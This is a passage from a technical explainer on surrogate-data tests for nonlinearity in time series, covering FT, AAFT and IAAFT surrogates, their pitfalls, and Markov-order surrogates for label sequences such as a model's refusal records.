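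Kugiumtzis tested an index of magnetic activity around the Earth and found a clear difference between the recording and its surrogates with IAAFT but not with AAFT. When he added the first nonlinear term to the forecast, the gap between the recording and the IAAFT surrogates rose from one standard deviation to seven. With AAFT surrogates, the test marginally rejected the null hypothesis for linear forecasts and did not reject it for nonlinear ones.

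### Records whose ends do not match

All three methods use the Fourier transform, which represents the recording as one cycle of a sequence that repeats forever. If the last value is far from the first, this sequence jumps where one cycle meets the next. The jump has power at all frequencies, and it stays confined to one moment only if the phases are precisely aligned. Randomising the phases spreads that power over the whole surrogate as rapid fluctuations that the recording doesn't have.

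Schreiber and Schmitz measure the mismatch as a share of the record's total variation:

$$\gamma_{\text{jump}}=\frac{(x_1-x_N)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

In a smooth simulated series of 1,500 points, a mismatch of only 0.45 per cent between the two ends made the surrogates visibly rougher than the original. A test based on nonlinear forecasting would easily detect the difference and reject a true null hypothesis. The problem is less serious in irregular series, where neighbouring values differ by about as much as the two ends do.

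The usual remedy is to cut the record so that its ends match. In the example, using a stretch of 1,350 points reduced the mismatch to 0.00001 per cent, and the roughness disappeared. The slopes at the two ends should also match, especially in smooth data.

If no suitable stretch exists, the analyst can avoid the Fourier transform by using simulated annealing. A program repeatedly swaps pairs of recorded values and generally keeps the swaps that bring the shuffled series' ordinary autocorrelation closer to the recording's. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that worsen the match, so that it doesn't settle on a poor one. Making one such surrogate took six hours on a late-1990s desktop computer.

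A record with a strong rhythm should contain a whole number of cycles, as well as having matching ends. Suppose it contains ten and a half. No wave in the Fourier transform has that frequency, so about 40 per cent of the rhythm's power goes to the wave with ten cycles and another 40 per cent to the wave with eleven. In the original record, the phases of these and the weaker waves combine to give a steady rhythm. With random phases, the two main waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the rhythm in the surrogate swells and fades.

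Theiler, Linsay and Rubin produced this effect with a sine wave plus noise. Although that process is linear, the surrogate test gave strong evidence of nonlinearity in 2,048 points. Shortening the series to 2,014 points, close to a whole number of cycles, produced good surrogates. If a model's scores have daily and weekly rhythms, the equivalent precaution is to analyse a whole number of weeks.

### Phase correlations that hide nonlinearity

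The errors described so far mostly produce false rejections. AAFT and IAAFT can also make a test miss real nonlinearity, because the steps that restore the recorded values can make the phases depend on each other again. The surrogates then contain nonlinear structure themselves, so the recording differs less from them. Schreiber and Schmitz raised this possibility in 1996, warning that IAAFT might converge partly by adjusting the phases.

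Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, replaced two points in a linear series with large spikes and found such correlations in its surrogates. The correlations remained after the spikes were removed from the surrogate. The researchers also found them in surrogates of the Lorenz system, a standard example of a chaotic system.

*Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2012) then examined two real recordings, the X-ray brightness of the galaxy Mrk 766 and the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index. It made 200 surrogates of each type and measured the correlation between the phases of nearby frequencies. Up to 138 IAAFT and 110 AAFT surrogates had correlations more than three standard deviations from zero. Independent phases would, on average, produce fewer than one such surrogate in 200 at any given spacing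 between frequencies.

These correlations between neighbouring phases affected the test statistic, the nonlinear prediction error. Among the IAAFT surrogates of the galaxy data, the two had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.94). Neither AAFT nor IAAFT detected nonlinearity in either recording at the three-standard-deviation level.

Räth and colleagues propose splitting the test in two. The analyst first replaces the recorded values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, as in step 1 of AAFT, and compares the result with its own FT surrogates. A second test checks whether the original values were Gaussian. With this method, the difference reached eight standard deviations for the galaxy and six for the Dow Jones.

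This comparison changes both the surrogates and the series under test, so phase correlations may not account for all of the improvement. A few extreme days in the share returns can dominate the prediction error until remapping brings them closer to the rest. The earlier Lorenz experiment is cleaner, because Räth and Monetti remapped the series before applying any method. They compared IAAFT with a new algorithm that draws one set of random phases for each surrogate and reimposes it in every round. The recording's prediction error differed from the surrogates' average by 33 per cent with IAAFT and by 70 per cent with the new algorithm. Both differences were significant, at 5.1 and 5.8 standard deviations, so the chaos was still detectable with IAAFT, though the contrast was weaker. When Räth and Monetti also let the spectrum vary between surrogates, as it does between runs of a real process,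 the IAAFT result fell to 2.1 standard deviations, while the new algorithm's was 5.9.

Kugiumtzis objects to remapping because a result for the remapped series may not apply to the original. This objection is weaker if the null hypothesis is that the original is a monotone rescaling of a linear series. The remapped series then approximates that linear series, so a test on it addresses the same hypothesis.

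### Checks to run on the surrogates

**Spectrum.** Cakiroglu and colleagues measure how much the surrogate's Fourier amplitudes differ from the recording's, as a fraction of the recording's, and exclude any case where the average difference exceeds 0.02. A fixed limit is useful but may not be strict enough, because a small error shared by all the surrogates can still cause the test to reject the null hypothesis.

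Kugiumtzis proposes running the surrogate test first with a linear statistic, such as the lag-1 autocorrelation or the error of the best linear forecast. If the recording differs from the surrogates on that statistic, the surrogates have failed to reproduce its linear properties, and a rejection with a nonlinear statistic would be weak evidence of nonlinearity. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin used this check on the brightness of a white dwarf star. After they smoothed the data, an estimate of fractal dimension differed from the surrogates by about four standard deviations, though never by more than 8 per cent. A linear statistic also differed, so they dismissed the apparent nonlinearity.

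The values in AAFT surrogates, and in IAAFT surrogates that end with step 4, should be identical to those in the recording once both are sorted. Any difference is due to a programming error. For the exact-spectrum version, the analyst should compare the distribution of the surrogate's values with the recording's, particularly at the extremes, and look for impossible values such as negative waiting times.

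To check the phases of each surrogate, the analyst correlates the phase at each frequency with the phase one step higher, then repeats this for larger steps up to about ten. A record of 1,000 points has about 500 phases, so these correlations should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The analyst can compare them directly with the correlations from FT surrogates of the same length. Plotting each phase against its neighbour also helps, because an ordinary correlation treats angles just above 0 and just below 2π as far apart when they are almost the same.

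If the phases are correlated, the analyst can repeat the test with FT surrogates of the remapped series. If that test rejects the null hypothesis but the IAAFT test doesn't, this suggests that structure in the IAAFT surrogates hid the effect. Cakiroglu and colleagues made a similar comparison using plain FT surrogates, and the two methods agreed. Looking up similar stretches reduced error by 43 per cent on the original electricity data, but increased it by 32 per cent on the FT surrogates and 26 per cent on the IAAFT surrogates.

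## When do the two controls together separate nonlinear dynamics from a marginal effect?

An FT surrogate differs from the recording in two ways. Its phases are random, and its values roughly follow a bell curve even if the recording's values don't. Either difference could cause a rejection. A rejection caused only by how often each value occurs, regardless of order, is a marginal effect.

Shuffling keeps every recorded value, so a marginal effect cannot make a shuffle test reject. A recording that differs from its FT surrogates but not from its shuffles therefore shows a marginal effect and no evidence of structure in time. If both tests reject, they still do not establish nonlinear dynamics, because linear correlation is enough to explain the shuffle result and unusual values the FT result. The analyst then needs IAAFT surrogates, which keep the values and almost exactly preserve the spectrum.

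### Six series with known origins

The outcome also depends on the test statistic. Nagarajan, in *Surrogate testing of linear feedback processes with non-Gaussian innovations*, used approximate entropy, which measures how hard a series is to predict from its recent past. For each pair of neighbouring values, a program finds the other pairs that match it to within 0.2 standard deviations, then calculates the share that still match when the next value is included. Approximate entropy is roughly the average negative logarithm of that share, so a repetitive series scores low.

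This statistic responds to both the order and the distribution of the values. The table shows whether each test would reject for a long series. "No" means the test rejects only at its normal false-alarm rate.

| Series | Shuffle | FT | IAAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from a skewed distribution | No | Yes | No |
| First-order autoregressive, or AR(1), series with Gaussian noise | Yes | No | No |
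| Exponential of that AR(1) series | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AR(1) series with skewed noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent draws, with a step in the rate of large errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A series can consist of independent draws from a skewed distribution, such as the waiting times of an agent that acts at random moments. Every order of the draws is equally likely, so the shuffle test has nothing to detect. The IAAFT surrogates contain the same values and, because the spectrum is essentially flat, are close to ordinary shuffles. The FT surrogates have Gaussian values instead. If the draws come from an exponential distribution, their approximate entropy in a very long record is about 1.98, compared with 2.34 for the FT surrogates, because exponential draws crowd together near zero and match each other by chance more often. The FT test therefore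 rejects, although the series has no structure in time.

Each value in the **AR(1) series** is 0.95 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. Shuffling destroys this dependence, so the shuffle test rejects. The series satisfies the null hypotheses of the FT and IAAFT tests, so neither should reject.

Taking the exponential of every value in a Gaussian series with memory turns ordinary peaks into bursts. The shuffle test rejects its null hypothesis because the series still has memory, and the FT test rejects its own because the values are no longer Gaussian. The IAAFT test should not reject unless the surrogates are inaccurate, because its null hypothesis allows for a fixed monotone rescaling.

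Nagarajan tested a milder rescaling of the same kind of series, y = x√|x|, with 4,096 points and 99 surrogates. The series' approximate entropy differed from the FT surrogates' average by 36 standard deviations, but from the IAAFT average by less than one. The test with AAFT surrogates also avoided a false rejection. Schreiber and Schmitz had found frequent false rejections with AAFT for the same process, but they used a nonlinear prediction error and shorter series.

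The logistic map computes each value from the previous one without noise, and its behaviour is chaotic. Its autocorrelation is nevertheless zero at every lag, so a shuffle test based on the lag-1 autocorrelation would reject only about 5 per cent of the time. With approximate entropy, all three tests reject. In the recording, a value near 0.2 is always followed by one near 0.64, and none of the surrogates preserves this rule.

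Nagarajan also simulated an AR(1) series with skewed, exponentially distributed noise. It differed from its FT surrogates by 55 standard deviations, from its AAFT surrogates by 30 and from its IAAFT surrogates by 11. Yet the series is linear, since each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus noise, as in the Gaussian series. The noise produces sudden rises, which then fade by 5 per cent per step. A linear Gaussian process cannot reproduce this pattern because it looks the same forwards and backwards, even after rescaling. Response times that jump when a server fails and then recover gradually could give the same result. Nagarajan regards this as an inherent limitation of the method, since the noise in natural systems need not be Gaussian.

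**A step in the rate.** Suppose each entry records how far a model's score lies from its usual level. Some deviations are large, and these are equally likely to be positive or negative. Halfway through the record, the rate of large deviations rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The entries are independent and their average stays at zero, so their autocorrelation is zero and the IAAFT surrogates are again close to ordinary shuffles. The surrogates spread the large deviations across the whole record, whereas most of those in the original fall in the second half. All three tests therefore reject, although no entry depends on an earlier one.

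If the average shifts, the outcome is harder to predict. The spectrum includes part of the shift as slow waves, which the FT and IAAFT surrogates reproduce, so the result depends on the size of the shift and on the statistic. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls the general problem the "nonstationarity trap", because surrogates are stationary by construction but the recording may not be.

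A single event can have the same effect. Schreiber and Schmitz simulated a linear series and gave it one large kick, which produced a spike. IAAFT took more than 400 rounds to converge and replaced the spike with many shorter ones. The test then rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 per cent level with both statistics they recommend. Making separate surrogates for each segment of a record can help with slow drift, but *Surrogate data for non-stationary signals* excludes jumps and spikes from this approach.

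The shuffle and FT tests both reject for the last four series in the table, so together they cannot distinguish a rescaled linear process from chaos. The IAAFT test rules out the rescaled linear process but leaves the other three possible. Andrzejak points out in *Nonlinear Time Series Analysis in a Nutshell* that a rejection leaves open every process that lacks at least one of the properties in the null hypothesis. To argue for nonlinear dynamics, an analyst therefore needs separate evidence that the process was stationary and that the shape of the noise doesn't explain the result.

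### Radioactive decay and other marginal effects

The mistake in the first row of the table can happen with real data. Rapp, Albano and colleagues (1994), in *Phase-randomized surrogates can produce spurious identifications of non-random structure*, analysed random numbers from radioactive decay by dividing their range into a small alphabet of symbols. Comparisons with shuffles and with Gaussian-scaled phase-randomised surrogates (another name for the AAFT type) correctly indicated that the data were random. The comparison with FT surrogates gave what Rapp and colleagues call a "dramatic, and totally spurious" identification of structure.

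A calculation shows how dividing data into symbols can cause this. Among 1,000 independent waiting times drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, the longest will typically be about seven and a half minutes. If the analyst labels everything below the midpoint of the range "short" and everything above it "long", about 98 per cent of the waiting times are short. The sequence is therefore highly repetitive, with an entropy of about 0.16 bits per symbol. In an FT surrogate, the midpoint is close to the mean, so about half the values fall on each side and the entropy is close to 1 bit. Dividing the data at the median would give equal numbers of the two symbols in both the recording and the surrogates, and the difference in entropy would disappear.

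Rapp and colleagues argued that results from FT surrogates should be confirmed with Gaussian-scaled ones. For data that can't be negative, such as waiting times or the hormone concentrations that Schreiber and Schmitz mention, the FT test is unnecessary because its null hypothesis is obviously false.

FT surrogates can also mislead when the null hypothesis is true. In *Surrogate data pathologies and the false-positive rejection of the null hypothesis*, Rapp, Cellucci and colleagues filtered normally distributed random numbers to produce a linear Gaussian series. Tests with badly constructed FT surrogates still indicated deterministic, nonlinear structure, and the researchers traced this false positive to numerical errors.

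Researchers still publish tests without an amplitude-adjusted control. Akingbade (2026), in *Null-Validated Topological Signatures of Financial Market Dynamics*, studied daily Bitcoin returns from 2020 to 2025. The statistic measured how prominent the loops are when short sequences of returns from a sliding window become points in space. For each window, Akingbade compared it with the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of 30 surrogates:

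| Surrogates | Windows below the range | Windows above the range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 11.1% | 14.6% |
| FT | 46.4% | 2.9% |

About 5 per cent of windows should fall on each side by chance. The shuffle result suggests that order matters, but neighbouring windows overlap, so they are not independent tests. Akingbade interprets the FT result as evidence of nonlinear organisation beyond linear correlation.

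A marginal effect could explain much of that result. Daily returns have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, with more extreme values and more values close to zero. For the same overall variance, most windows would then contain a tighter cluster of points, and smaller loops, than windows of Gaussian data. This fits the large share of windows below the FT range and the much smaller share below the shuffle range, since the shuffles contain the same returns as the recording. The data may also have nonlinear structure, but an IAAFT comparison would test for that better.

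### Quantities that the surrogates preserve

An analyst cannot test a quantity against surrogates that preserve it, because the recording and every surrogate have the same value. The test never rejects the null hypothesis, whatever process produced the data.

Shuffling preserves the histogram and every statistic computed from it, including the mean, the variance and the overall refusal rate. A claim that a model's scores vary too much, or fall into two clusters, therefore needs a different control.

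If a researcher reports a daily rhythm because the spectrum peaks at 24 hours, phase randomisation cannot show whether that peak is larger than chance would produce, because every FT surrogate has the same peak. FT surrogates also have the same autocorrelation as the original record, apart from small differences at its ends, so they cannot test claims based on autocorrelation either. IAAFT surrogates cannot test claims based on the histogram or the spectrum.

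The restriction is less obvious for detrended fluctuation analysis, a common way to measure long memory. The analyst subtracts the mean from the series, adds up the values to form a running total, and divides the total into windows of length n. The analyst then removes a straight-line trend from each window and calculates the typical size of the remaining fluctuations, F(n). If F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, α is about 0.5 for independent values and larger for a series with persistent memory.

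The square of F(n) is an average of products of two recorded values, and the autocovariance nearly determines averages of this kind. FT surrogates therefore have almost the same α as the recording, even if the recording is chaotic, so a matching exponent is no evidence that the process is linear. A shuffle test can use α, because shuffling destroys the autocovariance, but a rejection only shows that the series has some kind of dependence.

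### Time-reversal asymmetry

Linear correlations do not determine the average cubed change over a lag τ, so an analyst can use it to look for nonlinear dynamics:

$$A(\tau)=\frac{1}{N-\tau}\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{N}(x_t-x_{t-\tau})^3$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each change and gives large changes much more weight. If a score rises by one point on each of four days, falls by four points on the fifth and then repeats the cycle, the average change is zero, but the average cubed change is (4 × 1 − 64)/5 = −12. Reversing the series gives +12. For the logistic map, the long-run average cubed change at lag 1 is −3/32, or about −0.094, because its values tend to climb in several steps and drop in one.

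The test should be two-sided, because the asymmetry can go in either direction.

Even with this statistic, the surrogates must have the same distribution of values as the data. Independent exponential draws have no direction in time, so their expected asymmetry is zero. But their measured asymmetry scatters about 1.4 times as widely as that of their Gaussian surrogates, so in a long series an FT test at the 5 per cent level would reject about 17 per cent of the time. Comparing the draws with shuffles or IAAFT surrogates avoids this problem.

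Some nonlinear processes have no asymmetry of this kind. Schreiber and Schmitz (1997), in *On the discrimination power of measures for nonlinearity in a time series*, simulated the Lorenz system and added noise with the same spectrum as the signal. In 1,000 tests at the 10 per cent level, the asymmetry statistic rejected the null hypothesis 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. The Lorenz equations stay the same if two of their three variables change sign, including the one that Schreiber and Schmitz recorded. Each rise is therefore as likely as its mirror-image fall, so the cubes cancel.

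Taking differences of a rescaled linear series can also create an asymmetry in time. When Schreiber and Schmitz took five-step differences of the exponential of a linear series, the result rose slowly and fell fast, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 per cent level. Differencing had turned the asymmetry between high and low values into an asymmetry in time.

### Nonlinear prediction error

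Nonlinear prediction error compares each value with a forecast based on similar stretches of the recording. Let **x**_t stand for the latest m values up to time t, and F(**x**_t) for the average of the values that followed other stretches within a distance ε of it. Over n forecasts, the error is

$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big(x_{t+1}-F(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)^2}$$

For the logistic map, m = 1 is enough. If two values differ by 0.01, the values that follow them differ by no more than 0.04, so the forecasts are accurate. After shuffling, similar values no longer have similar successors, so the error is at least about 0.35, the standard deviation of the series.

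A low forecast error alone does not show nonlinearity, because linear correlation also makes a series predictable. Andrzejak compared several simulated series of 2,048 points, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The program forecast five steps ahead by averaging the values that followed the five most similar stretches, ignoring any stretch within 30 steps of the current one. For independent Gaussian noise the error was about 1.1. This agrees with theory, because forecasting with the average of five unrelated values raises the error variance from 1 to 1.2, and √1.2 is about 1.10.

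Andrzejak also simulated two linear series in which each value was 0.95 or 0.98 times the previous one plus noise. The lowest possible prediction errors five steps ahead are 0.63 and 0.43, respectively. In the simulation, the 0.98 series was easier to predict than a Lorenz series with added noise, so the raw errors could not separate linear from nonlinear processes. Comparing each series with 19 FT surrogates did separate them. The linear series had the same errors as their surrogates, while the Lorenz series, with or without added noise, had lower errors than theirs.

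The test is one-sided because nonlinear structure should improve forecasts. The analyst should fix m, ε and the forecast distance in advance, or count each combination as a separate test.

Prediction error misses structure that affects how far the next value will be from the average but not in which direction. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* mentions economic models in which the past determines the variance of the next value but not its mean. The step in the rate of large errors is similar. Recent large errors suggest the next will be large too, but the best forecast of its value is still zero. Neither prediction error nor time-reversal asymmetry is a good statistic for such a record, although approximate entropy would detect the change.

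A low prediction error also does not prove chaos. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,875 measurements of electrical activity in the brain during an epileptic seizure. The prediction error was lower for the recording than for any of 99 IAAFT surrogates, so they rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 per cent level. But the error was still more than half the recording's standard deviation, and they considered chaos in the narrow sense unlikely.

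### When the test does not reject

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. When power is low, a failure to reject gives little information about the process.

Schreiber and Schmitz measured power by repeating the tests on many series that they knew to be nonlinear. They worked at the 10 per cent level, so a power of 0.10 is no better than chance:

| Series | Time-reversal asymmetry | Nonlinear prediction error |
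|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system with noise, 2,048 points | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Laser experiment with added noise, 1,000 points | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Sum of 16 independent chaotic maps | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Neither statistic was always better, though Schreiber and Schmitz recommend a simple prediction error for general use. They also doubt that a test with a power below 0.7 is useful in practice, and even the better result for the Lorenz system was below that.

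Power also depends on the length and complexity of the recording. In simulations, *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* found stronger evidence of nonlinearity in longer series, and weaker evidence when the series was a sum of several independent chaotic ones. An average score for a deployed model may combine data from many users and servers, which could hide nonlinear behaviour in the same way.

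Both tests can also miss nonlinear dynamics when measurements are too far apart. In the logistic map, a small gap between two values doubles at each step on average, so a gap of 0.001 grows to the size of the whole range in about ten steps. If an analyst records only every tenth value and has 1,000 of them, even the closest matches are almost useless for predicting the next value. Shuffle and IAAFT tests would then reject no more often than for independent draws, although a fixed rule without noise produced every value.

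Schreiber and Schmitz had a similar problem with 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure. The series' prediction error did not stand out from those of 99 IAAFT surrogates. They suggest that the process may be linear, the statistic may be unsuitable, or one monthly series may capture too little of a complicated system. They consider the last explanation the most likely, given what physicists know about the climate.

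The surrogates can also reduce the test's power. Räth and colleagues found that phase correlations in IAAFT surrogates hid nonlinearity. An analyst can check power by simulating the effect with the same length and noise as the recording, and counting how often the test detects it. If the test detects the simulated effect in 95 per cent of cases, a failure to reject is fairly good evidence against an effect of that size.

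### A two-stage test on fast radio bursts

Fast radio bursts are flashes of radio waves that last about a millisecond and mostly come from other galaxies. Some sources repeat, and astronomers want to know whether the timing of one burst depends on earlier ones. In *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, Kimpson and O'Leary (2026) studied three repeating sources using shuffles and then IAAFT surrogates.

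They calculated the waiting times between bursts within each observing session and joined the sessions into one sequence per source. They then divided the waiting times into four equal-sized classes, from short to long, and used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of hidden states that would predict the next class as well as possible. The test statistic was the statistical complexity, which is the memory, in bits, needed to keep track of those states. It is zero for a process without memory.

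Kimpson and O'Leary made 1,000 shuffles and 1,000 IAAFT surrogates for each source. The shuffles tested for any memory, and the IAAFT surrogates tested whether linear correlation could account for it:

| Source | Waiting times | Complexity (bits) | p-value, shuffles | p-value, IAAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRB 20121102A | 1,613 | 1.12 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| FRB 20201124A | 877 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.098 |
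| FRB 20220912A | 193 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.391 |

They conclude that FRB 20121102A and FRB 20201124A both have memory. Linear correlation may explain most of the memory in FRB 20201124A, though a smaller part may be nonlinear. They call the evidence for a nonlinear component in FRB 20121102A suggestive.

That evidence is weak. Kimpson and O'Leary repeated the analysis with two, three and five classes. They corrected the shuffle results for these four tests but not the IAAFT results. Applying the same correction to the IAAFT results raises the p-value for FRB 20121102A from 0.032 to about 0.13.

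Changes in the average burst rate are another possible explanation. When Kimpson and O'Leary shuffled waiting times only within sessions, neither FRB 20121102A nor FRB 20201124A showed significant memory after correction. The memory came mainly from some sessions being much more active than others. For FRB 20121102A, the order of the sessions also mattered (p = 0.02). A sequence joined from sessions with different rates may not be stationary, so it could differ from IAAFT surrogates for the same reason as the record with a step in its error rate.

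The study also shows how a statistic can miss real structure. With only two classes, the complexity of FRB 20201124A was zero, as if the source had no memory. But a simpler statistic, the information that each class gives about the next, was higher than in the shuffles (p = 0.026). Kimpson and O'Leary attribute the zero to the algorithm, which also missed known structure in simulated data when they used few classes.

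They treat the lack of memory in FRB 20220912A as inconclusive because the telescope could observe this source for only 10 to 15 minutes at a time. When they cut the data from the other two sources into similarly short windows, the evidence of memory in those sources was suppressed as well.

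## What replaces phase randomisation when outputs are words, labels or yes/no flags?

Phase randomisation splits a series of numbers into waves, but many records of model behaviour consist of refusals, labels or words. An analyst can convert these to numbers and run the usual programs, but the result then depends partly on conversion choices unrelated to the model's behaviour.

### Equal values and arbitrary codes

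The FT surrogate of the block record RRRRAAAARRRRAAAA was no longer a series of refusals and answers. AAFT and IAAFT restore the recorded values by rank, which works badly when many values are equal.

AAFT begins by giving each recorded value a Gaussian number of the same rank. If half the entries are refusals, they are all tied, and the program has to assign them the upper half of the Gaussian numbers in an arbitrary order. A random order adds noise, which weakens the correlation. For a long record with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the calculated average for AAFT surrogates is only 0.21. Almost any test would reject the null hypothesis because of that difference alone.

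IAAFT ranks the output of its Fourier step, where ties are rare. With yes/no data, the rank step is a cut-off. If the record has eight refusals, the eight largest numbers become refusals. Very regular records can still produce ties. The FT surrogate of the block record has six positive values, six negative ones and four zeros, so two of the zeros must become refusals, and which two depends on the sorting program. One choice gives RRRAAAARRRRAAAAR, which is the block record with its starting point moved, while another gives RRRAAARRRRAAAAAR, which has uneven blocks.

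Schreiber and Schmitz's iterative procedure may also stop before the spectrum is close to its target. It ends when a correction to the spectrum no longer reorders the values, and in a yes/no record most reorderings only swap one refusal for another, which leaves the record unchanged.

With three or more labels, the spectrum depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose a model repeats the cycle answer, refuse, answer, clarify. If answer is 0, refuse is 1 and clarify is 2, then 82 per cent of the variance has a period of two requests and 18 per cent a period of four. If answer is 1, refuse is 0 and clarify is 2, all the variance has a period of four. Phase randomisation preserves the spectrum, so the null hypothesis also depends on the numbers assigned.

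Researchers who study text also have to choose how to turn symbols into numbers. Montemurro and Degli Esposti (2025), in *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, review codes based on a character's ASCII number, a word's frequency and a word's length. They conclude that detecting correlations is highly sensitive to this choice. An analyst can instead make a separate yes/no series for each label, marking where it occurs. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but the analyst must then test several series and correct for multiple testing.

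### The null hypothesis for a yes/no record

A yes/no record can be coded with any two different numbers, because the choice affects only the scale of the spectrum. For such a record, however, the IAAFT null hypothesis becomes a clipped Gaussian process, in which a hidden value follows a linear Gaussian process and the output is "yes" whenever that value is above a fixed threshold. The hidden value might be how dangerous a stream of requests appears to the model, with a refusal whenever it passes the threshold.

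If the threshold is the median, the correlation r between two outputs follows from the correlation ρ between the hidden values:

$$r=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

*A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020) gives this formula for the autocorrelation at every lag. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*, explain the arcsine geometrically. The two hidden values can be written as W₁ and ρW₁ + √(1 − ρ²)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. The point (W₁, W₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both hidden values are positive for directions that span an angle of π/2 + arcsin ρ, out of a full circle of 2π, so this has probability 1/4 + (arcsin ρ)/2π. Both are negative with the same probability. Subtracting the probability that the outputs differ from the probability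 that they agree gives the formula, (2/π) arcsin ρ.

Clipping always weakens a correlation that is neither zero nor perfect. A hidden correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.33, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.71.

Recording outputs as labels or flags also breaks the test's assumption that the measurement is invertible, because nobody can recover the hidden value from a refusal. In a footnote to *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz acknowledge that even rounding measurements falls formally outside the null hypothesis. They did not treat rounding as a serious problem because they had seen no dubious rejections from it, but they added that this decision might prove premature.

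An analyst can avoid the rank step by simulating the clipped process. They convert each autocorrelation r of the record to ρ = sin(πr/2), generate a Gaussian series with those converted correlations, and clip it at the median. These copies come from a fitted model, so they match the record's refusal rate and autocorrelation only on average.

### A simple chain that is not a clipped Gaussian process

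In a two-state Markov chain, the next entry depends only on the current one. A model that tends to repeat its last decision would produce such a record. This is one of the simplest forms of memory, but the clipped Gaussian null hypothesis generally does not include it.

The lengths of successive runs in a Markov chain are independent. *Effective computations of joint excursion times for stationary Gaussian processes* (2020) cites a classical result that no non-trivial Gaussian process has exactly independent intervals between crossings of its mean.

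Krishnamachari and Gutierrez, who study radio packet delivery, point out that clipping creates extra memory even if the hidden process is Markov. A recent change of state indicates that the hidden value is close to the threshold, so another change is more likely. Suppose the hidden value is 0.71 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, which gives the outputs a lag-1 correlation of 0.5. After two refusals, the next request is refused 78 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent after an answer and then a refusal. In a symmetric two-state Markov chain with the same lag-1 correlation, both figures are 75 per cent.

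That comparison is generous to the test, because the two processes have different correlations at lag 2 (0.33 for the clipped process and 0.25 for the chain). IAAFT surrogates aim to match the record at every lag. A clipped Gaussian process with suitable hidden correlations can do this for the chain, and the two are then very hard to tell apart. If refusals and answers are interchangeable, the probability of three refusals in a row depends only on the autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2:

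$$P(RRR)=\frac{1+2r_1+r_2}{8}=\frac{1+1+0.25}{8}=\frac{9}{32}$$

Both processes have this value, and every other sequence of up to three entries also has the same probability in both. Even for four refusals in a row, numerical integration gives a probability of 21.1 per cent in both, to one decimal place.

The difference appears sooner if refusals are rare. In a chain with a refusal rate of 10 per cent and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, three refusals in a row have a probability of 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in the matching clipped process. A test based on counts of such runs would probably need tens of thousands of requests to detect the gap. With that much data, rejecting the null hypothesis may mean only that the model tends to repeat itself.

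### Surrogates that keep pairs and triples

The distinction between linear and nonlinear dynamics is less useful for labels than for numbers. An analyst who records only whether each value of the chaotic logistic map is above 0.5 gets a series statistically identical to fair coin tosses. Asking how many earlier labels affect the next one is more practical.

A Markov chain of order n is a process in which the next entry depends only on the previous n. Order 0 means independent draws. To test each order, the analyst makes copies that keep the counts of progressively longer words. The record 001101 is short enough to list them all:

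| What the copies keep | Null hypothesis | Possible copies of 001101 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single symbols | Independent draws | 20 |
| First symbol and counts of pairs | Markov chain of order 1 | 4 |
| First two symbols and counts of triples | Markov chain of order 2 | 1 |

The record contains the pair 01 twice and the pairs 00, 11 and 10 once each. The only sequences that start with 0 and have the same pair counts are 001101, 001011, 011001 and 010011. Under any first-order chain, all four have the same probability, which is the probability of starting with 0 times p₀₀ p₀₁² p₁₁ p₁₀, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that j follows i. These copies therefore meet the conditions that Moore and Altmann set for constrained surrogates, and the test is exact for any record length and any statistic.

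The smallest possible p-value with four sequences is 1/4, so this record is too short to reject a first-order chain. At order 2, the only sequence is the record itself, so the test can never reject a second-order chain.

### Drawing the copies and choosing the order

Longer records have too many copies to list, but Whittle's formula gives their number. In 001101, the symbols that follow a 0 are 0, 1 and 1, which have three possible orders. The symbols that follow a 1 are 1 and 0, which have two, so there are six combinations. The last symbol to follow a 0 must be a 1, or the sequence would end before using all its pairs. Four of the six combinations meet this condition, and each gives one sequence.

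Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, use this count to draw each valid copy with equal probability. Their algorithm builds a copy one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol with probability proportional to the number of valid sequences that would remain after that choice. In an example with 80 possible sequences, it picks 0 as the second symbol with probability 20/80 and 1 with probability 60/80. It never makes a choice that leaves no valid way to finish the copy, and the computation grows in proportion to the length of the record. For higher orders, the algorithm treats each word of n symbols as a single state.

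Pethel and Hahs use an entropy statistic, which they credit to a 1998 paper by van der Heyden and colleagues. It measures the average uncertainty about the next symbol, given one more past symbol than the null hypothesis allows. If that extra symbol improves predictions more in the record than in the copies, the test rejects the hypothesised order.

*Whittle Surrogate* (Pethel, 2024), the page for the accompanying software, gives a record of 30 zeros and ones in which a 0 almost never follows another 0. The shuffle test (order 0) rejects independence, with a p-value of 0.0001. The p-values are 0.44 for order 1 and 0.82 for order 2, so a rule that depends only on the current symbol is enough to explain the record.

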